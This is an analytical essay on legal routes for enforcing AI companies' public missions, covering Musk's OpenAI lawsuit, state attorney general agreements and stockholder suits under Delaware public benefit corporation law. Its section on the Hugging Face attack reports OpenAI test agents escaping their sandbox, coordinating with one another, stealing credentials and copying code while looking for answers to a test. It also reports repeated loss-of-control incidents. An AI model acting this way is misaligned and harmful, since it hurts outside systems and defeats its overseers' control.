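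### Limitation periods and gradual change

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Under California's discovery rule, these periods start only when the person suing learns of the wrong or has good reason to suspect it. Musk filed his federal case on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before 5 August 2021. The news site devtake gives later cut-off dates of 5 August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

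Much of OpenAI's change had happened by then, and Musk had noticed some of it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk starts to suspect that he is being "swindled" |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary and says it will cap investors' returns |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
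| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off date for the charitable trust claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more |
| August 2024 | Musk files his federal case |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have seen how far it had gone until the $10 billion deal. He had a point about disclosure. OpenAI had announced a cap on profits, but there was no evidence that Altman told him the cap exceeded $250 billion, or told him about the nonprofit's transfer of nearly all its intellectual property. The judge twice refused to rule on the deadline before trial because the facts were in dispute. After hearing all the evidence, the jurors evidently thought he had known enough to sue earlier.

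A company that abandons its mission gradually is safer from a lawsuit than one that does so overnight, even if the outcome is the same, because a donor who sues early may seem premature and one who waits may miss the deadline. In 2019 OpenAI could say that its subsidiary would fund the mission, that the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary and that investors' returns were capped, so a suit would have looked premature. Each later deal went only a little further than the last, and by the time the overall change was plain, the deadline for challenging the early steps had passed.

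There are still good reasons for a deadline. Witnesses forget, and other people make plans assuming that nobody will object. Microsoft, for example, had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023. A deadline also discourages an enforcer from delaying a claim until it will do the most damage. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

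Courts could keep the deadline for suing without rewarding a charity for abandoning its mission gradually if they treated each new step as a separate breach with its own time limit. California does this for some repeated wrongs. In *Aryeh v. Canon* (2013), its Supreme Court let a customer sue over recent overcharges even though the first ones were years old. If courts did the same for charities, someone with standing could challenge a restructuring in 2025 without having sued over a subsidiary in 2019. A charity could also agree in its articles that the time limit will not start to run until it publishes the full terms of a transaction, which would give it a reason to publish them promptly.

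Public officials have more time. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so an official who began investigating when Musk filed his case could still have challenged the 2019 transfer.

### A competitor as enforcer

Unlike most potential enforcers, Musk could pay for years of litigation and wanted to win badly enough to do so without a reward, since he asked for the damages to go to the charity. He was also hard to buy off. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn had expected him to settle at the last minute, but he went through with the trial.

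Tallarita's argument for setting ambition against ambition seems to support suits by such a plaintiff. A competitor understands the technology and watches the company closely. Its lawyers can force the company to produce documents that no journalist or donor could get. Without the suit, the public would probably never have read Brockman's notes or learned how high the profit cap was. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that OpenAI's win "does not unburn what was burned" in three weeks of testimony. Even a hostile bid can be useful, because it gives regulators a price to compare with what insiders propose to pay for a charity's assets.

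But a competitor gains from anything that hurts the company, whether or not it helps the mission. Musk runs xAI for profit, and Gonzalez Rogers found it ironic that he was building a company "in the exact space" whose dangers he described. Removing OpenAI's leaders and undoing its structure would have set back one of xAI's main rivals. Those changes might also have left the charity poorer, since the defence put the nonprofit's stake in the company at about $200 billion. Sending the damages to the charity removed Musk's financial interest in the award, but he still had an interest in the rest of the remedy.

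A rival with its own motives can also lose the case for everyone else. If the jury had reached the unclean hands defence and accepted it, OpenAI could have escaped a valid claim because of how Musk recruited engineers. The public would have borne the loss despite having no part in that conduct. Musk refused to settle, but another competitor might drop a strong case in exchange for a licence or a supply contract, which would be harder for a judge to spot than a cash payment.

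A competitor is therefore better at starting a case and finding evidence than at choosing the remedy. A court could hear a competitor's claim but take advice on the remedy from the attorney general or an independent expert. The attorney general could also authorise a relator with less of a conflict of interest. By April 2025 a coalition of labour and charitable groups, along with former OpenAI employees, had objected to the restructuring. Some of them might have been suitable, but they would have needed money, which section 5142 does not provide. California turned Musk down and conducted its own negotiations with OpenAI.

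## State attorneys general and their agreements with OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit without first having to argue, as Musk did, that they had standing. In October 2025 both states agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring, and in return OpenAI made roughly 20 promises about its mission and governance. The agreements give only the two attorneys general the right to enforce these promises.

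### Powers and limits

California's attorney general is primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, making charities follow their articles and protecting their assets. According to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), which records California's agreement with OpenAI, this authority extends to out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

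An attorney general can demand documents before filing a suit, but a private plaintiff normally has to sue first. If the documents show a breach, the attorney general can ask a court to stop it and to recover charitable assets. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that opposed the restructuring, argued in *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that California could make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars to other nonprofits.

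If a charity is incorporated in California, the state's attorney general can also ask a court to remove its directors for fraud or breach of duty. California's attorney general would have a harder time removing OpenAI's directors than Delaware's would, because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and states usually leave a corporation's internal affairs to the state that chartered it.

In OpenAI's case, the threat of delay probably mattered as much as any of these powers. Investors are reluctant to put billions of dollars into a restructuring that a state may ask a judge to undo. The two offices could therefore win concessions without going to court, but only while OpenAI still needed their agreement.

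The incentives to use these powers are weaker. Tallarita called state attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, and OpenAI's restructuring shows how much work one charity can create. California's investigation took about a year and a half. Delaware's took more than a year, and its attorney general's office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Attorneys general also handle crime, consumer fraud and lawsuits against the state. The officials who do the work get no share of the assets they recover.

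Voters in both states elect their attorneys general. An official who wants to be re-elected has a reason to pursue a famous company, especially over something that frightens people, but less reason to check every year whether a committee has enough staff. A successor may also have different priorities.

These priorities can enter a negotiation about a charity, as child safety did with OpenAI. In September 2025, while they were reviewing the restructuring, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about ChatGPT's effects on children. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wanted the company to verify users' ages and find out how ChatGPT was involved in the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The final memorandum includes a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers. That promise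 fits a mission to benefit humanity, but the state also bargained for something that has little to do with the mission.

The memorandum's first numbered promise is to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California. According to its preamble, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta listed the company's commitment to stay in the state alongside its promises on safety and charitable assets. A state that wants to keep a company's jobs and tax revenue risks losing them if it enforces the company's mission strictly.

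### Pressure from groups that could not sue

Charities, unions and campaigners had no standing to challenge the restructuring, so they tried to persuade the state attorneys general, who did. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote repeatedly to California's attorney general. Its third letter, *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, argued that the for-profit business effectively controlled the nonprofit that was supposed to control it. It cited as evidence that OpenAI's safety leaders had left and that the board had not known about important product decisions.

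Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. On 9 April 2025 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders, petitioned Bonta to investigate. The petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, accused OpenAI of moving its nonprofit into positions of "successively reduced control and influence". Later that month, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published an open letter under the name Not For Private Gain, asking both attorneys general to stop the plan.

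In May, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control and the business beneath it would become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Delaware's account credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Musk's lawsuit was also under way, and the judge had recently offered an early trial. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these contributed to the decision.

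In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI told Bonta that the coalition's petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject OpenAI's proposal to give the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion. It argued that OpenAI as a whole had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. If that was true, a larger stake would make the nonprofit richer without restoring its control.

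Campaigning also exposed these groups to legal costs. In 2025, in its defence against Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal demands for documents and testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Midas Project and Encode, an AI policy group. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. He said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

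OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out whether a competitor was behind the campaign. But messages about a state bill have little to do with whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, and a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to object to such a request. That expense easily deters a group from complaining to an attorney general when it can win nothing by doing so.

### What California can enforce

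The California memorandum is a contract between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit. The company is not a separate party, although many of the promises concern its conduct. If the company broke one of them, the attorney general would have to sue the nonprofit, which could then use its control of the company to correct the breach.

The company's certificate of incorporation must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This is much stricter than the ordinary requirement that directors balance the mission against those interests.

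The rule depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and the memorandum does not define the term. A decision to release a model is plainly about safety if the model might help someone build a weapon. A decision to cut prices or to move engineers from testing to product development also affects safety, but a board could call it a business decision. Even when the rule applies, an enforcer has to prove what the directors were thinking, which would be difficult if the minutes mention only the mission.

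The memorandum also preserves the powers of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee over the company. The attorney general receives the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, along with any material amendments, and must be notified in advance of material changes to the committee's authority.

**Notice of major changes.** The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

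- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's stated mission
- a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the special shares that carry its control
- a move of either headquarters out of California

This gives the attorney general time to object but not a veto. If OpenAI went ahead anyway, the office would have three weeks to prepare a case and ask a judge for an injunction. OpenAI cannot shorten that period by omitting material facts, because a notice without them does not count as filed. But the list does not include the release of a new model, however dangerous. It covers changes in who controls OpenAI and for what purpose, and the company could do a lot of harm without changing either.

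The attorney general can hire experts to review a transaction that requires the 21-day notice and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs. This removes one advantage a rich company has over a public office. But the provision is limited to those transactions, so it would not cover hiring an engineer to check whether a safety test had been adequate. The money also comes from the charity rather than from the company whose conduct may have made the review necessary.

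Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI has to provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" for these meetings. This should help the office spot gradual change, which defeated Musk's case, but only if officials know what to ask.

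At least once a year, OpenAI must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. The public gets no other regular information under the memorandum. Because OpenAI chooses the contents and is asked to demonstrate progress, the report is unlikely to cover its failures in much detail.

**Disputes and remedies.** The Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute about the memorandum. The parties did not agree to a fine or automatic forfeiture for a breach, or to an independent monitor. If OpenAI broke a commitment, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order it to comply, and that order is the most likely penalty.

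California's larger threat is that it could challenge the restructuring itself if OpenAI concealed something important. The state agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and it expressly waived none of its rights. The threat weakens with time, because a judge has more reason not to undo the restructuring as more investors rely on it.

Neither side can terminate the memorandum alone, which makes it stronger than a promise OpenAI's board could rewrite. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without a judge's approval or a public hearing. Some promises could lapse earlier. The nonprofit controls the company and can veto changes to the company's mission only while it holds the special voting shares, which the nonprofit's board may decide to give up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control and require notice.

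**People outside the agreement.** The terms apply only to the parties, so a former employee, a donor or a campaign group would find it very hard to sue over a breach. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's conduct with the published promises, send evidence to the attorney general and complain publicly if the office does nothing. They could also ask the attorney general for permission to sue as relators, but the office had already refused Musk's request.

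### Delaware's statement

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same commitments by attaching conditions to a Statement of No Objection, whereas California signed a contract. Both states secured the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the committee's power to halt releases, and advance notice of major governance changes. Delaware's version omits the promise to keep the headquarters in California.

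A contract is easier for a judge to enforce as written. But Delaware law defines the duties of OpenAI's directors, so Jennings could sue over a breach of those duties without relying on the statement.

Having two enforcers also makes the promises harder to weaken. If a new California attorney general released OpenAI from a commitment, the company would still be bound by any matching commitment in its agreement with Delaware. But the two offices negotiated together and might also agree to relax the terms together.

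### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) used public information to assess OpenAI's record on 20 promises from the agreements. The campaigners who wrote it, from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had opposed the restructuring and still considered it "a major loss for the public".

| Finding | Number of promises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the safety committee's power to halt releases |
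| Presumed compliant | 8 | Advance notice of major changes; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the company's board |
| Too early to judge | 2 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; the annual report |

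The reviewers could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the promises. They presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because no public information suggested a breach. They had no way to learn, for example, how often OpenAI met with the attorneys general or what they discussed.

The best evidence that the safety rules had any effect came from Musk's trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. Without the trial, the public might not have known that the committee had ever used its power.

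The reviewers worried most that the committee's part-time members lacked the staff to supervise a company of OpenAI's size. They found no public evidence that the nonprofit had employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away grants. The memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. But the agreement that sets out the details is private, so the reviewers could say only that the company may have broken this promise.

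The memorandum's deadline for a new director produced a clearer result. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In July it added two directors, but they joined both boards. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, to the nonprofit's board alone.

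*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of OpenAI published in October 2026, gave the company little credit for this. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still served on both boards, and the critics suspected that OpenAI had made the appointment for publicity after a serious safety incident. The promise still worked as intended, because it had a number and a date that let anyone tell whether OpenAI had kept it. Two nonprofit-only directors out of 11 were enough because the memorandum did not ask for a majority.

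The critics also complained that OpenAI had dropped safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain still rated the promise about the mission as kept, because it knew of no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The critics had a stronger complaint about conflicts of interest. According to the report card, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after signing the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but does not forbid such deals.

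### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that preceded Christiano's appointment was the first major test of the agreements. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

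Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, describes warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. From 12 May, agents from supposedly separate tests exchanged messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI did not use its monitors for reading the models' reasoning during these tests. It learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly.

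The public does not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's authority covers the development and release of models, so it could have intervened. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

Other states reacted first. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and a coalition of other states wrote to OpenAI about its failure to check that its test environment was secure. They told the company to stop the tests until it could show that the tests were safe, and to protect employees who reported dangerous conduct, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Iowa, Pennsylvania and Alabama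 could investigate a danger to their own residents even though they had no restructuring agreement with OpenAI.

California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November Bonta sued the company and the nonprofit that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

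This is close to an accusation that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule, but the title page of the complaint cites two other laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its experiments endanger anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet.

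These laws suit the facts better than the memorandum does. The mission-only rule governs what the company's directors consider, but employees seem to have made many of the decisions that led to the attack. The state can show that OpenAI misled the public by comparing the company's statements with its conduct, without proving that a director put profit first. It can show a nuisance by concentrating on the danger. The Unfair Competition Law also carries a financial penalty, which the memorandum lacks. The memorandum does not bar these claims, because it preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

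The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, they would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count each customer the company misled, which could make the total much larger. Any penalty on the nonprofit would come out of charitable money. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices and remove the danger. Those orders could change how OpenAI tests its models, which a fine might not.

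A drawback of suing companies for failing to live up to their public statements is that they can protect themselves by promising less. Not For Private Gain found a possible example in OpenAI's safety policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with California's AI safety law, which penalises companies that break their own frameworks. The new framework is narrower than OpenAI's older voluntary policy. Under the older policy, for instance, OpenAI works with outside evaluators, while under the new one it only "may" seek outside input.

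The dispute over information may matter as much as the penalty. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its loss-of-control incidents, according to the complaint. The state alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. For the past year, the memorandum had also entitled the attorney general's office to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations. If the allegation is true, neither a contract nor a subpoena was enough to get a full account from OpenAI, and the state will have to ask a judge to compel one.

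OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. He pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and continuing cooperation with Bonta's office. He also objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

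Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but OpenAI's incident was larger, and states were already suing the company over other matters. Florida sued in June 2026, and by November at least eight states had alleged that ChatGPT harmed children and gave users dangerous advice. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names Altman personally as well as the nonprofit.

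Some of the outsiders who spent two years petitioning attorneys general have now gone to court themselves. On 12 November, four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had helped write the September review of OpenAI's promises. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) seeks a court order rather than money. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property, but the attorney general does not have to.

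## Stockholder suits to enforce a public benefit purpose

State attorneys general have power over OpenAI because it began as a charity and a charity still controls it. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, and its mission is the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs), stockholders are the only outsiders who can sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting that benefit. Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013, but its courts gave no direct guidance on PBC directors' duties until July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also worked on Anthropic's share sale.

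### What directors owe, and to whom

Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. The section does not rank these three, so a board could give safety nine-tenths of the weight or one-tenth and still claim to have balanced them.

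Under Section 365(b), however, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated benefit is to humanity, but people cannot sue to enforce it merely as members of the public.

The same subsection contains a safe harbour that protects directors who meet its conditions. A decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, the deference that courts give to directors of ordinary companies.

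Under section 365(c), owning company stock, even a fortune in it, does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when choosing between profit and safety, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. If a director has no conflict, failing to balance the two does not count as bad faith. Most large companies' certificates excuse directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith, so a PBC's directors seldom risk their own money by neglecting the mission.

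A company can reverse this last rule in its certificate. An AI company that wanted to make its promise more credible could state there that failing to balance is bad faith, which would expose its directors to personal liability.

### How a stock-market listing opens the courts

Section 367, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (Delaware Code, 2023), lets stockholders sue only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, owning $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. The two thresholds are equal for a company worth $100 million, and the gap between them widens as the company's value rises above that.

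| Value of company | Stake needed if private | Stake needed if listed | Listed stake as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million | 0.0002% |

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The day before, a plaintiff would have needed $30 billion of stock to sue, based on the company's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. After the listing, a plaintiff needed only $2 million. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, so about 20,600 shares were enough. Plaintiffs can also combine their holdings, so forty people with $50,000 of stock each would qualify.

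Section 367 counts shares and ignores votes. Anthropic's founders can outvote every other holder on general matters, but they cannot outvote a lawsuit.

OpenAI was still private in November 2026, so the 2% test applied. The blogger jeanne-s (2026) lists its largest holders as Microsoft with 27%, the OpenAI Foundation with 26% and SoftBank with 11%. The foundation can replace the directors without suing them, and the other two invested to make money. Employees together hold about 25%. If that stake consists of shares rather than options, employees who own about a twelfth of it could together meet the 2% test and sue.

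Many stockholder suits are derivative, which means the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Section 327 requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit to have owned stock when the directors did what the suit complains of. A campaign group therefore has to buy shares before the breach occurs. It also has to keep them until the case ends. It needs some extra stock too, because a group with exactly $2 million of stock would lose its right to sue if news of the breach lowered the share price before it filed.

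A derivative plaintiff must also ask the board to bring the claim, or show that asking would be futile because too few directors could consider the request impartially. Futility could be difficult to show at Anthropic, where trustees with no financial stake choose four of the seven directors, because judges more readily leave the decision to a board that is more independent.

### Who would bring such a suit

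According to jeanne-s, the statute reserves mission suits for people with strong financial reasons not to bring them. That is true of someone who owns 2% of a giant company. If a suit forces a $1 trillion company to delay a model and its shares fall by 1%, a 2% holder loses $200 million. But someone with $2 million of stock, which is enough to sue if the company is listed, loses only $20,000. Listing the company's shares therefore removes most of the barrier to suing and most of what a stockholder would lose by winning.

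It doesn't give stockholders a reason to sue. If the suit instead recovered $1 billion for the company, the same small holder would gain $2,000. The other stockholders would get almost all the benefit without paying for the case, so each would rather someone else sued. If the case cost $20 million, as in the earlier example, only a plaintiff who cares a great deal about the mission would go ahead.

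Lawyers solve this problem in ordinary stockholder suits by working for a share of what they win. Delaware courts can also order a company to pay the lawyers of a stockholder whose suit gave the company or its stockholders a substantial benefit, even a nonfinancial one. But a judge might doubt that stockholders benefited from a ruling that lowered the value of their shares. The plaintiff could answer that the stockholders had invested in a company with a public purpose, but that argument is untested, so a lawyer who relied on it would be taking a large risk. Delaware at least forbids companies from adopting rules that make losing stockholders pay the company's legal costs.

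Nonprofits are the most likely plaintiffs. Campaigners already buy shares to propose resolutions at stockholder meetings. A group that buys $2 million of stock can sell it later, though at a loss if the price has fallen. Lawyers would probably cost far more than the stake. A charity would also have to justify tying up that much money in one volatile stock.

Pension funds have the money, and some sue companies regularly, but their trustees must serve retirees. The trustees could argue that enforcing the mission protects the fund's other investments. For example, if a fund has $1 billion in an AI company and $50 billion in other companies, a suit that lowers the AI company's value by 5% costs the fund $50 million. If the suit also prevents an accident that would have lowered the value of the other companies by 0.2%, it saves the fund $100 million.

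The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, rejected a related argument against Meta in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). It held that directors of an ordinary company serve stockholders only as owners of that company, so Meta's board did not have to protect their other investments. A PBC's board must consider everyone its conduct materially affects, which gives a diversified fund a better argument. The fund would still have to show that the suit was likely to prevent the accident.

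Many Americans will own shares in Anthropic through index funds and workplace retirement plans, as Revell (2026) explains in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. They will have little say in whether to sue, because the fund holds the shares and its manager decides. Index-fund managers compete on low fees and have little reason to pay for a case that would help rival funds equally.

Current and former employees may be better placed to sue. Many own stock, some since long before the listing, and they know more than any outside investor about how the company makes safety decisions. But suing could end their careers, and confidentiality agreements may restrict what information they can use.

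Experience at other listed PBCs suggests that a low threshold does not lead to many suits. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, which became a PBC in 2021. Stockholders with $2 million in shares have been able to sue these companies for years, but no Delaware court has ruled on whether any of their boards neglected its mission. The companies may have behaved well, or nobody may have thought a suit was worth the cost.

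If someone does sue, the company will find it hard to buy off every stockholder who could sue, because a company worth $1 trillion has many holders with $2 million of stock. But the other holders would need their own evidence and would have to sue before the time limit ran out.

### The first decision on PBC directors

The plaintiffs in the first Delaware case on PBC directors' duties wanted to protect their investment rather than a mission. They owned nearly 30% of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in North America. MPower had to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to meet the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders, the investment firms Tilden Park and King Street, offered $20 million.

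In return, the firms could convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 at MPower's last funding round in 2021. The firms' combined stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%, leaving everyone else with about 15%.

MPower's board left the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for a less damaging offer. The chief executive and one of the company's lawyers recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock wrote to demand one. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a vote. The plaintiffs sued that August.

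Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* on 29 July 2026. He first had to decide whether a rule from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon applied to a PBC. Under that rule, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available, and judges examine whether they acted reasonably, a test known as enhanced scrutiny. Cook held that a PBC's directors have no duty to seek the highest price, because a duty to pursue only price would contradict their duty to balance.

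Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they distrusted him with a public forum. Directors of an AI company that is a public benefit corporation, however, could reject a higher bid from someone who planned to cut its safety research.

Cook left open whether judges should still apply a modified form of enhanced scrutiny when control of a PBC changes hands. If they did, they might ask whether the directors' balancing "fell outside the range of reasonableness". This test would let a judge examine the balance itself, whereas under the safe harbour a judge looks mainly at how the directors reached it. But the test would probably apply only to unusual events such as a sale of control, and not to most decisions about releasing a model.

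The safe harbour decided the case. The plaintiffs admitted that the committee was disinterested, and their complaint that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal concerned only the stockholders' financial interests. Cook wrote that plaintiffs who accuse a PBC's directors of being uninformed must address all three interests that directors have to balance.

The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had not balanced anything, but they had not alleged this in their complaint, offered facts to support it or used their right to request company records. They also could not show that no sensible person would have approved the deal. Cook equated that standard with waste, which requires a company to get essentially nothing for what it gives up, but MPower had received money it urgently needed.

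### What the decision means for a mission suit

The ruling favours a board that gives up profit for its mission, but a board that does the opposite can use the same safe harbour. Cook did not have to consider a complaint that a board had neglected the public benefit, so it remains unclear how much attention to the mission is enough.

The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a possible loophole in the requirement to address all three interests. If plaintiffs must show that directors failed to inform themselves about all three, a director might escape liability by showing attention to just one. An AI company's board could then study revenue forecasts, ignore safety and still count as informed. Since hardly any board ignores money, the balancing requirement would be almost useless to a plaintiff trying to enforce the mission. But the opinion also says directors must consider all three interests,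 and Morrison Foerster advises boards to consider and document each one.

The law firm Akerman gives companies similar advice. It tells boards to record in their minutes how they balanced stockholder and public interests, and to point out in court when plaintiffs sued without first asking for company records. Preparing for a possible suit may make directors discuss safety more often. It may also lead them to put the same paragraph about humanity in the minutes whatever they decide.

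A plaintiff would have the best chance against a board that did nothing about its mission. Suppose directors approved the release of a powerful model without asking for test results, and the minutes mentioned only revenue and a competitor's launch date. A judge could find that the directors were uninformed without deciding how much weight safety deserved. If they had read a safety report, discussed it for ten minutes and released the model anyway, the suit would probably fail.

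Cook thought a plaintiff might even prove bad faith by showing that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. He added that section 365(c) appears to block that argument, at least in a claim for damages, unless the directors have a conflict of interest. An AI company's stockholders would therefore mostly seek a court order. That remedy fits a suit over the company's mission, because a premature release may have made the company richer and left it with no loss to recover.

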